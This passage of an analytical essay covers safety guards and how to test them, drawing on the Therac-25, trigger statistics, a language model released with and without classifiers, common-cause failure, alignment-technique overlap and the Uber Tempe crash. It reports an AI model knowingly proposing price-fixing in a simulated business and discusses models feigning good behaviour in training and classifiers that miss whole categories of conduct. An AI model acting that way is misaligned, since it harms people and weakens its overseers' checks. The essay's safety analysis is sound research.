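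This happened twice in the spring of 1986 at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, to an experienced operator who typed quickly. The first patient was supposed to receive 180 rads of radiation but, according to later simulations, received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. Both patients died. At least one of the other four Therac-25 overdoses had a different software cause.

After the second Tyler accident, Frank Borger, a physicist at the Chicago centre, tried to reproduce the error on his Therac-20 and couldn't. Two months later he found the connection. The centre used its machine for teaching, and whenever a new class started, fuses blew and breakers tripped, shutting the machine down, sometimes three times a week. The trouble would then disappear for months. Borger realised that new students make many different mistakes and correct them in odd ways. By experimenting, he found that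 certain sequences of edits coincided with blown fuses, and that the Therac-25 bug was responsible. In Chicago the bug was only a nuisance, because the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

The guard worked. Two machines had the same bug, and only the one with less hardware protection hurt anybody, which is about as good a natural experiment in favour of hardware guards as one could expect. But the blown fuses had also been evidence of a software fault since the centre acquired the machine, and nobody understood this until patients had died elsewhere. Leveson and Turner write that the Therac-20's problems went unrecognised because its interlocks had prevented any injuries.

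It is less clear whether the Therac-20's clean record led AECL to trust the software. Leveson and Turner give only general reasons why companies drop interlocks, such as expense and a perhaps misplaced faith in software. AECL's 1983 safety analysis did leave out any remaining software errors, partly on the grounds that use "under field conditions" had reduced them. If hardware on the machines in the field caught the errors, their good record was poor evidence about the software. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines.

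The fault came to light only because AECL removed the interlocks, which someone could cite in favour of testing without guards, but Borger's students had been producing the same information at no risk to anyone. People also misread the Therac-25's own triggers. In both Tyler accidents the machine shut itself down too late and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's documentation did not explain. The operator was used to the machine often stopping for no serious reason, so in the first accident she pressed a key to continue, and the patient felt a second shock. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the message in a day of tests, and the hospital put the machine back into service. The hospital's own physicist, Fritz Hager, learned with the operator's help to bring up Malfunction 54 at will, and so found that fast editing caused the overdoses.

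Operators could originally clear such a stop with one keystroke. AECL later changed the machine so that any dose-related interruption suspended the treatment, and the operator had to re-enter every setting before restarting.

### Counting accidents and counting triggers

A small calculation shows how much a tester loses by looking only at accidents. Suppose a policy proposes a dangerous action in one episode out of 1,000, where an episode is one run of the task from start to finish. The guard stops 99% of these actions, and any that gets through causes an accident. In 10,000 test episodes, the policy makes about 10 dangerous proposals, so the expected number of accidents is

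10,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.1

The chance of seeing no accident is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. Over the same period, the guard triggers about 10 times. The table also shows a policy that is ten times worse and one that is ten times better.

| Dangerous proposals | Expected accidents in 10,000 episodes | Chance of no accident | Expected triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 episodes | 1 | 37% | 99 |
| 1 in 1,000 episodes | 0.1 | 90% | 9.9 |
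| 1 in 10,000 episodes | 0.01 | 99% | 1 |

An accident-free test barely helps testers tell the last two policies apart. If they start out thinking the two equally likely, they should end up only 52% confident that they have the better one. Ten guard triggers should make them almost certain that they have the policy in the middle row, which is more than a million times likelier than the other to produce that many.

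If 10,000 episodes pass without an accident, testers can be 95% confident that the guarded system has fewer than about 3 accidents per 10,000 episodes. But because the guard lets through only one dangerous action in a hundred, the policy itself could still be proposing one in about 3% of episodes, thirty times the true rate of one in 1,000. If testers also count the guard's triggers and find ten, they can place the policy's rate between roughly one in 2,100 and one in 540 episodes.

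Switching the guard off would hardly improve this estimate, because testers would count about ten accidents instead of about ten triggers. With a guard this good, testers can record triggers and learn nearly as much about how often a policy goes wrong as they would from an unguarded test, without anybody getting hurt. This weakens the case for unguarded testing, but only for that question.

The ten triggers provide much less evidence about the guard. A guard that stopped only 74% of dangerous actions would still have about a 5% chance of stopping ten in a row (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). To confirm a rate of 99%, testers would need about 300 triggers without a miss, which would take about 300,000 episodes with this policy. Testers can trigger the guard much faster on purpose, as Nesti and colleagues did by driving their rover at a wall.

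### One model with and without its guards

In June 2026, Anthropic released one language model in two forms, which makes it possible to compare the same policy with its guards on and off. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 was for a small group of vetted organisations. Fable 5 had classifiers that screened for requests related to hacking, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities. When they flagged a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. Mythos 5 had some of these safeguards lifted.

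Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the two versions, gives hacking scores only for the model with its safeguards off. One test asked models to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Because the classifiers triggered consistently on hacking tests, Anthropic judged that Fable 5 would do about as well as Opus 4.8. An outsider who could test only Fable 5 might therefore have concluded that the model succeeded about a tenth as often as it could.

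The guards hid the model's willingness to do harm as well as its skill. Anthropic runs automated audits in which another AI model plays a user and tries to draw out bad behaviour. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 was about as susceptible to misuse as Opus 4.8. In a smaller set of audits with safeguards on, Fable 5 appeared less susceptible than Opus 4.8. Someone who compared only the two public products might have thought the newer model had better judgement, but the difference probably came largely from its classifiers. In more than half of the audit transcripts, the safeguards triggered and Fable 5 handed requests over to Opus 4.8, which supports this explanation.

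### What trigger counts leave out

False interventions can outnumber real ones in a trigger count and hide the differences between policies. Suppose the guard in the calculation also stops a harmless action in one episode out of 200. That adds 50 triggers to a 10,000-episode test. The policy in the middle row of the table now triggers the guard about 60 times, and the policy that is ten times safer triggers it about 51 times. Chance alone moves such totals by seven or eight, so the testers can't tell the two policies apart unless someone sorts the real triggers from the false ones.

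Many of the triggers counted for Fable 5 had nothing to do with dangerous behaviour. Anthropic had deliberately made the classifiers cautious so that it could release the model sooner, and for the time being most requests about biology or chemistry went to Opus 4.8, harmless or not. The trigger rate depended heavily on what people asked. Anthropic reported triggers in fewer than 5% of ordinary sessions. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that ranks AI models, recorded them in 9% of the tasks in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but in only 2% of a set of realistic office tasks. The Therac-20 also tripped often when students were at the console and hardly ever between classes. Because a trigger rate depends on the inputs as well as the policy and the guard, a test with routine inputs can miss a fault that beginners run into three times a week.

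A second limit is that no guard detects everything. The Therac-25 measured the dose with sensors called ion chambers, which read low because the intense beam overwhelmed them. During the first Tyler accident, the machine detected a problem with the dose but displayed an underdose, 6 units delivered out of 202 requested, when the patient had received far too much.

Andon Labs, which tests AI models by having them run simulated businesses, put Fable 5 in charge of a vending machine in competition with Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 was the only one of the three to propose fixing prices. It described this as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and went ahead. The classifiers guarding Fable 5 did not send any requests to Opus 4.8 during these tests because they do not cover price-fixing, so anyone using triggers as a general measure of misconduct would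 have recorded none.

The calculation above assumes that the guard misses dangerous actions at random. If it always misses the same kind, the policy can propose that kind in every episode without triggering the guard, and the only evidence will be the accidents. Testers therefore also have to look for harm directly.

The third limit is that a guard interrupts the episode. Suppose the warehouse robot's brakes come on two metres from a worker. The policy might have swerved at 1.8 metres or hit her, and the record would be the same in both cases. Counting every trigger as an accident gives an upper limit on the accidents the guard prevented, and counting none gives a lower limit of zero. That range is often too wide to be useful. The rest of the episode doesn't help, because it starts from a standstill that the policy did not choose. A guard in log-only mode would let the episode continue but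 would not protect anyone.

Testing without guards has a real advantage in measuring what a language model can do, because a guard can hide most of an episode. In ExploitBench, models build attacks on the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 episodes, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. This is an excellent result for the guard, but it doesn't show how good the attacks would have been. Anthropic could find that out only by running the model with its safeguards off. The model then gained the ability to run any code it liked in more than half of the test cases.

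### Which score belongs to the model?

Even ordinary tests of skill became hard to interpret. On Terminal-Bench, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 took over partway through 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts and finished them. If those attempts had succeeded at Opus 4.8's average rate and the rest at Mythos 5's, Fable 5 would have scored about 86.9%. The 2.6-point shortfall could be chance, or perhaps harder tasks triggered the classifiers more often or switching models partway through hurt performance. Anthropic gave no separate score for Fable 5 on another benchmark, in which models reconstruct a program from its compiled form, because the classifiers treat the whole task as hacking.

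Outside testers could not get access to Mythos 5, so they had to decide how to handle questions that triggered the guards. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports so many refusals on biology and hacking questions that the company let Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable 5 refused. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter *The Batch*, gives the scores Vals AI published with Opus 4.8's answers included and with every refusal counted as a failure. On Vals AI's overall index, the two scores were nearly the same, at 75.14% and 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th.

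Opus 4.8 had therefore supplied correct answers to more than a third of those science questions. Mythos 5 scored 94.1% in Anthropic's own test, so the mixed score was close to the model's real ability, and the seemingly stricter score was far off. The mixed score was close only because Opus 4.8 is also very good at these questions. On the Firefox test, where Opus 4.8 is ten times worse, a mixed score would have been badly misleading.

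Another option is to score only the tasks in which the guard did not intervene. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed by itself, and GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the same tasks. This method can skew the scores, because the guard may remove the hardest or the easiest tasks. The selection seems to have mattered little here, at least for GPT-5.5, which passed 24.0% of the full set.

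The three methods can also give very different scores. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports on a successor that Anthropic released in September. Weaker models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks in a benchmark called SRE Bench. The model scored 22.90% (60 tasks) with their help and 10.69% (28 tasks) when all 195 were counted as failures. It therefore solved 28 of the 67 tasks it worked on alone, or 42%. None of these three scores is the one the model would have had without its guards.

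Which score to use depends on the purpose. A programmer deciding whether to pay for Fable 5 needs the score with the fallback included, because that is the product on sale. Someone estimating what a thief could do with the stolen weights needs the score without safeguards. Reporting the share of tasks that triggered the guard next to the score would at least show readers how far apart the two might be. Some testers of Fable 5 could not easily do this, because Claude Code recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry rather than in the answer. They had to search the logs to find out which model they had been testing.

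### When the guard changes

A guarded model's score can also change when only the guard has changed. Anthropic temporarily withdrew Fable 5 after its launch, then re-released it with an additional classifier for hacking. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the model's score on a software engineering benchmark fell by about 10 points. Nearly all of the loss came from the half of the benchmark in which models diagnose faults in running software, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. The score on a separate benchmark of professional office work hardly changed. Mercor attributes the loss to the new classifier, which flagged more harmless programming requests and sent them to Opus 4.8. A tester who didn't know this would naturally have concluded that the model itself had become worse at finding bugs.

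Trigger counts shift for the same reason. Anthropic later retrained the biology classifier to allow a wider range of harmless requests, so a drop in triggers after that date doesn't necessarily mean that users or the model changed their behavior. Anthropic also says Fable 5.1's safeguards are more likely to trigger than those of another of its models, Claude Opus 5, so the model with more triggers may just have the more sensitive guard. Anyone comparing counts over time or between models has to keep the guard fixed, or run the old and new guards on the same transcripts.

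A guard is hardest to account for when it gives no sign that it has acted. Fable 5 originally had another safeguard, meant to keep competitors from using it to build advanced language models. According to Anthropic, the first version altered the model's capabilities while it was running. Users got no notice when this happened. After complaints, the company switched to the visible kind of fallback within days of the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). Before the switch, a researcher who got poor training code from Fable 5 could not tell whether the model or the guard had caused the problem.

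## Whether a crude guard fails independently of the controller

A guard that catches 99% of dangerous actions in a test may catch far fewer of the controller's real mistakes, because a situation that confuses the controller may confuse the guard too. Dust in a warehouse aisle, for example, could hide a worker from both the robot's cameras and its laser scanner. A second layer is worth only as much as its chance of working when the first has already failed:

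P(both fail) = P(controller fails) × P(guard fails, given that the controller has failed)

Suppose the controller drives at a worker in one encounter out of 1,000, and the guard misses one worker in 100. If the two fail independently, both fail in one encounter out of 100,000 (0.001 × 0.01).

Now suppose that a tenth of the controller's failures happen in thick dust, which also blinds the guard. The guard then fails in all of that tenth and in 1% of the rest:

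0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109

Both now fail together in about one in 9,200 encounters (0.001 × 0.109), eleven times the earlier rate. This is a common-cause failure, in which two or more layers fail for the same reason.

The guard is still well worth having because it prevents about nine accidents out of ten. But a better guard of the same kind would add almost nothing. Even if it missed only one worker in 1,000 in clear air, both layers would still fail in one encounter out of 9,900. Halving the share of failures that come from dust would help much more, reducing the rate to one in 16,800 with the original guard.

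Tests of the guard alone would hardly reveal the problem. The dust causes trouble in only one encounter out of 10,000, so it raises the guard's overall miss rate from 1% to 1.01%. Engineers have to measure how often the guard misses in the encounters where the controller fails. In 100 of those, they should expect about 11 misses instead of one.

### The beta factor

Engineers have a standard shortcut for such calculations. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* defines the beta factor, β, as the share of a component's failure rate that comes from common causes, such as vibration, miscalibration or poor maintenance. The model also assumes, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains, that a common cause makes every component in the group fail at once. If each of n identical components fails with probability q, then approximately

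P(all fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

The first term doesn't contain n, so extra components can't reduce it. With q = 0.01 and β = 0.01, two components fail together about once in 5,050 occasions and ten components about once in 10,000, so adding eight components only halves the risk. If the ten were independent, they would all fail once in 10²⁰ occasions.

A neural network and a laser scanner are not identical components, so the dust example applies β only to the controller's failures. The harder problem is estimating β. Engineers can do this for pumps and valves from years of maintenance records, but a policy that changes with every round of training has no such records.

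Direct testing soon becomes impractical as the required failure rate falls. To be 95% confident that both layers fail together in fewer than one encounter in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 encounters without a joint failure. The US aviation regulator allows at most one failure per billion hours of use for safety-critical parts of an airliner. Showing this with the same confidence would take about three billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to replace experimental evidence.

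### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Some software engineers hoped that versions of a program written separately by different people would fail independently. In N-version programming, these versions all run at once and the system uses the majority answer. Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

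Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same bugs from all of them. The researchers then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

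Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times. They did so 1,255 times. At least three programs failed on 704 of those inputs, and eight failed together on two of them.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The shared faults involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, shared several faults with others.

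Majority voting still helped a great deal. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average failure rate of 7 in 10,000 for a single program and 4 in 100,000 for a group of three, a reduction of about 17-fold. Based on the failure rates of the individual programs, the reduction would have been more than 600-fold if they had failed independently. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, likewise finds clear evidence that differently designed programs are more reliable together than one alone, but no agreement on how much more. *N-version design versus one good version* (Hatton, 1997) considers the gain large enough to prefer several versions to a single good one, especially where the consequences of failure are serious.

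Critics at UCLA argued that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA group's own study had not tested for independence. A NASA study of 20 programs had tested for it, using a development process close to UCLA's, and also found that the programs did not fail independently. Knight and Leveson also reported that seemingly unrelated errors in different parts of the code sometimes made programs fail on the same input, apparently because some inputs were harder to handle.

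Programs written by AI also tend to fail on the same inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes how Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment by having coding agents from five vendors write the missile program in three languages. If the Pascal programs had failed independently, two or more would have been expected to fail together on 6 inputs, but this happened on 426. The expected and actual counts were 6 and 424 for Rust, and 57 and 424 for Python. Buying a controller from one AI company and a guard from another may therefore provide less independence than it seems to.

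The 27 students all had to solve the same awkward geometry problems. By contrast, the two-metre stop on the warehouse robot has a much simpler task than the controller, so it can't repeat the controller's mistakes in planning a route. But dust can still make both of them fail.

### When an extra layer adds risk

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued that an extra layer of protection can make a system less safe. His article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) is about the armed guards who protect nuclear sites. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to add more of them. Sagan warned that this could backfire in three ways, which Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes at length.

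The first is that a new component can bring down all the others. Sagan's example is the jet engine, which can explode and destroy the aircraft along with its remaining engines. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) gives a version with deliberately bad engines. Each has a 10% chance of failing during a flight, one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft, and the aircraft can fly on one engine. The chance of losing the aircraft is then as follows.

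| Engines | Chance of losing the aircraft |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% |
| 2 | 2.8% |
| 3 | 3.0% |
| 4 | 3.9% |

An aircraft's second engine prevents far more accidents than it causes, but a third and fourth cause more explosions than the total losses of power they prevent. Boeing used this reasoning, with much better engines, when it gave the 777 two engines instead of three or four. Safety devices can also cause accidents. At the Fermi nuclear reactor, one broke off and blocked the flow of coolant to the core.

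Sagan's second mechanism is shirking, in which people take less care when they believe someone else will deal with a problem. His third is overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because they feel protected. On the night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers worried that cold weather would stop a rubber seal in the booster rocket from closing in time. Four managers at the company that made the booster at first supported a delay, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of a second seal, which the cold also stiffened.

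Several researchers thought Sagan had overstated these dangers. His model of shirking starts with one guard who is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The force is most effective with two guards, at 84%, and useless with six. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed that this result depends heavily on subtracting a fixed amount for each guard. If each new guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the force reaches about 92% with five guards and declines only slowly after that. With a multiplier of 0.95, it soon gets close to 100% and stays there for any force of realistic size. Nobody had published data that could show which assumption was right, so Bunn proposed collecting some from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already run.

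Bunn also pointed out that larger forces have advantages, since a site with enough guards can require two people to be present for every critical task, which makes it harder for one traitor to do damage. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, thought that redundancy as Sagan discussed it had little to do with nuclear security. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argued that an earlier article in the same journal had overemphasised redundancy's pitfalls.

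*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated Sagan's three mechanisms on a computer and supported two of them. Common failures could make extra guards counterproductive, and shirking both wasted effort and made the common failures worse. Overcompensation did not backfire by itself, but it left the system more exposed to a common failure. The simulation couldn't show how strong these effects are at real sites, because Ghaffarzadegan had to assume, for example, that hiring more guards than a site can supervise lets in more infiltrators.

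Hoepfer, Saleh and Marais (2009), in *On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures*, offer the most useful way to settle the dispute. They calculate the value of redundancy at different rates of common-cause failure, and conclude that engineers should try to reduce the common causes of failure instead of criticising redundancy in general.

Some of Sagan's worries apply to a crude guard more than others. A laser scanner can't shirk, although a supervisor who trusts it may watch the robot less closely. A policy can also come to rely on its guard, as some of the docking policies did, which has much the same effect as shirking. Overcompensation is probably the greatest danger, because engineers control how fast the robot goes. If they install a scanner and then double the robot's top speed, they may cancel the safety the scanner added.

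### Shared failures among AI safety techniques

AI companies also rely on defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether the layers are likely to fail together. Ten independent techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail in only one case in ten billion, but if they always failed in the same cases, they would be no better than a single technique.

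Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making a model safe with seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models. One trains a model on human ratings of its answers, another uses ratings from an AI system, and in the third a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three could fail under the same five conditions:

- AI capabilities advance very far or in sudden jumps.
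- The model starts to feign good behaviour early in its training.
- Training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes the model misbehave in many other ways.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- The model behaves well in training but generalises dangerously to new situations.

Every condition that could defeat training on human ratings could also defeat the other two techniques, so adding them would not protect against any of those conditions. The three share these weaknesses because they all adjust the same kind of network in similar ways and depend on someone being able to recognise a good answer.

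Other combinations looked better. Representation engineering, which detects and changes a model's internal activity, appeared vulnerable to only two of the seven conditions, early deception and dangerous generalisation. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, had more weaknesses but should be able to expose deception. Using both would leave dangerous generalisation as the main shared weakness, although whether debate works in practice is not yet known. Only "Scientist AI", a proposed system that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals, avoided that weakness. It would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future.

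These judgements come from reasoning about the techniques, not from experiments, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory and uncertain. They also left out monitoring and other controls outside the model, so they did not assess guards. They describe such controls as promising additions to defence in depth because they work so differently. A rule that blocks all traffic from a test machine doesn't depend on how the model generalises or on whether anyone can judge its answers. A misuse classifier is less clearly independent, because it is also a trained network and has to recognise harmful requests.

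### What makes a crude guard more independent

A second learned model can be a more accurate guard than a fixed rule and still prevent fewer accidents. Suppose the controller fails in one encounter out of 1,000. A learned guard misses only 0.3% of workers in ordinary conditions, but it was trained on the same images as the controller, and 30% of the controller's failures happen in scenes where this guard fails too. A crude guard misses 5% of workers, but only 2% of the controller's failures have a cause that also disables the guard.

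| Guard | Misses in ordinary conditions | Controller failures that also disable it | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.3% | 30% | 1 in 3,300 encounters |
| Crude | 5% | 2% | 1 in 14,500 encounters |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Dung and Mai would often put research effort into a less reliable technique if its failures overlap less with other techniques' failures.

Separate sensors probably matter most for a robot, since no program can react to a person who doesn't appear in its data. Engineers call the use of different inputs functional diversity. Aircraft can measure their altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite navigation. Downer warns that even different sensors share an environment. Strong buffeting could damage both a thermometer and a pressure gauge, and a collision could knock both the warehouse robot's cameras and its scanner out of alignment.

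Separate code prevents one bug from disabling both layers. When the European rocket Ariane 5 first flew in 1996, it had a guidance computer and an identical backup running the same software. In both computers, the software produced a number too large for the system to handle, and they shut down within milliseconds of each other. The rocket veered off course 39 seconds into the flight and broke up. A scanner with a few lines of its own code would not repeat a neural network's errors.

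The guard must also be able to act without the controller's cooperation, which the scanner can do because it has its own wire to the brakes. In systems that switch between a main controller and a backup, the component that makes the switch can fail too. Downer points out that engineers can't simply duplicate that component, because they would then need another one to choose between the copies. The two-metre stop doesn't need such a component, because it always overrides the controller.

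Training data is the clearest difference between crude and learned guards. If neither the controller nor a learned guard was trained on pictures of a worker carrying a mattress, both may fail to recognise such a worker as a person. The scanner has no training data and responds to any object within two metres, so it doesn't need to recognise anything. Dung and Mai also worry that AI systems could collude when one is supposed to check another, but a device that only measures distance can't collude.

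However, otherwise separate layers can fail together if they share staff or infrastructure. Downer describes a Lockheed L-1011 airliner on which the same staff checked all three engines and refitted the oil lines on each without the rings that prevent leaks. More than one engine failed in flight. A technician who mounts both the cameras and the scanner on the warehouse robot could make the same mistake on both. In OpenAI's 2026 incident, the common element was a package service, which supplies software to other machines.

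A guard that rarely acts can also stop working without anyone noticing. In 1995, the US aviation regulator criticised the Boeing 737's rudder control, in which a second sliding valve backed up the main one. The backup could fail undetected and leave the aircraft one fault away from disaster for long periods. Testing the warehouse robot's scanner with a dummy every morning can limit such a period to a day.

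### When the rule doesn't foresee the situation

A crude guard has no training data, but the people who write its rule still have to imagine how things could go wrong. In 2005, a Boeing 777 that had just left Perth, Australia, pitched upwards because an accelerometer, a sensor that measures changes in speed, had failed. The aircraft had a backup sensor in case one failed, but its designers had assumed that a broken accelerometer would put out zero volts. This one put out a high voltage, which the flight computer handled incorrectly. The crew returned safely to Perth.

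A rule can also be wrong because the people who wrote it considered something impossible. In 1982, all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 stopped over the Indian Ocean after it flew into volcanic ash. The industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of a four-engine failure as an instrument fault. In 1989, the tail engine of a DC-10 exploded and the fragments cut all three hydraulic systems, leaving the crew almost unable to steer. Pilots had no training for this because the aviation community had also considered it impossible.

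If the warehouse robot carries a pole that sticks out two and a half metres in front, the pole will hit a worker before the worker comes within the scanner's two-metre range. A scanner at ankle height may also miss someone leaning down from a ladder.

Unusual situations are also where a learned controller is most likely to fail, because its training data contain few examples of them. They can therefore make both layers fail even when the layers share no sensor, code or wiring. Downer makes a similar point about aircraft engines. If every designer plans for birds of up to four pounds, a 20-pound swan will be too much for all their engines, however different the designs.

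The choice of rule can reduce this overlap. The accelerometer's designers wrote its rule for one kind of failure, so it missed any other kind. The two-metre stop responds to an object's distance, so it works whether the controller has misread an image, crashed or come under an attacker's control. Similarly, a list of approved network addresses blocks even addresses that nobody thought of, while a list of forbidden addresses blocks only those that someone thought to include.

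## What false interventions cost, and the Tempe crash

A rule that stops a machine for anything unexpected also stops it for things that pose no danger. These needless stops, which can cause accidents as well as delays, are the most practical reason for removing a guard. A guard that can take control may also issue commands that conflict with the controller's.

### Why most interventions against rare dangers are false

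Adjusting a guard to miss fewer dangers usually leads to more false interventions. If engineers extend the warehouse scanner's range from two metres to four, the robot will stop in time for a worker who is walking towards it, but it will also stop for many more people who would never have crossed its path.

When the danger is rare, even an accurate guard is wrong most of the times it acts. Suppose a self-driving car makes 50,000 trips along one route and has to judge 100 objects on each trip, such as parked cars, cyclists and people on the pavement. That makes five million judgements. Suppose also that the car is really about to hit five of these objects, a rate of p = 1 in a million. The guard detects d = 99% of real dangers and brakes by mistake for f = 1 in 10,000 harmless objects. The share of its interventions that are justified is then

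dp / (dp + f(1 − p)) ≈ 0.00000099 / 0.000101 ≈ 1%

The guard brakes about 505 times, and about 500 of those stops are needless. For half its stops to be necessary, it would have to brake for harmless objects one-hundredth as often.

Such a guard may still be worth having. It prevents about five collisions but causes 500 needless stops, so it does more good than harm if a collision is over 100 times as bad as a needless stop. This is easily true for a warehouse robot that loses a few seconds per stop, even counting the reward a policy loses when the filter is too strict. It is less obvious for a car in fast traffic, where the driver behind may not stop in time.

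A guard can also wait for better information. A pedestrian who steps off the kerb five seconds ahead of a car may still turn back. Four seconds later her path is fairly clear, but the car has used up most of the distance it needs to stop. Uber and the US Air Force both built systems that waited before acting, with very different results.

### Two braking systems in one car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 44 mph. An operator employed by Uber sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, gave its final account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*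 (2019).

Volvo had equipped the car with its own emergency braking, which could warn a driver and then brake for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. It was active when a person drove the car and shut off automatically when Uber's system took control. Fortune (2018), reporting the NTSB's preliminary findings, gave Uber's reason as wanting to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior".

The final report gives two more specific reasons. Volvo's and Uber's radars worked on the same frequencies, so the systems were likely to misinterpret the signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize one command over the other if both systems sent braking commands.

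Uber's worry about false alarms also led it to make its own software hold off braking for one second in an emergency, a feature it called "action suppression". The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The first limit was about three-quarters of what the car could achieve on that road. During the one-second delay, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for a way around it. The operator could also take over, but the car didn't alert her when the delay began.

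If braking within the limits could still prevent a collision after the delay, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

Uber had some reason to be wary of needless braking. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, its test cars were involved in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the Uber car, although these totals don't show how often sudden braking was the cause. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay may be reasonable in a system under development, but objected that the delay, together with Uber's decision not to brake just to soften an impact, left fewer layers of protection.

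### The last six seconds

Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The table follows the car's own records.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
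| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path, so the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path, and the one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | The delay ends, the alert sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |
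| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The operator turns the wheel |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't detect that she was moving steadily across the road. Its designers also hadn't accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

The one-second delay probably mattered less than the limits on braking. Without the delay, the car could have started to brake 1.2 seconds before impact. If it had then increased its braking as fast as Uber's limit allowed, it would have lost about 5 × 1.2²/2 = 3.6 metres per second, or 8 mph, and still hit the pedestrian at roughly 35 mph instead of 39.

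### What Volvo's brakes might have done

Volvo simulated how its own system would have responded, using 20 combinations of walking speed and crossing angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. In 17 of the 20 simulations, the car slowed enough for the pedestrian to get out of its way. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

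Volvo's brakes would have come on only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software detected the emergency. Most of their advantage would have come from braking hard immediately. The earlier warning might also have made the operator look up about a second and a half sooner.

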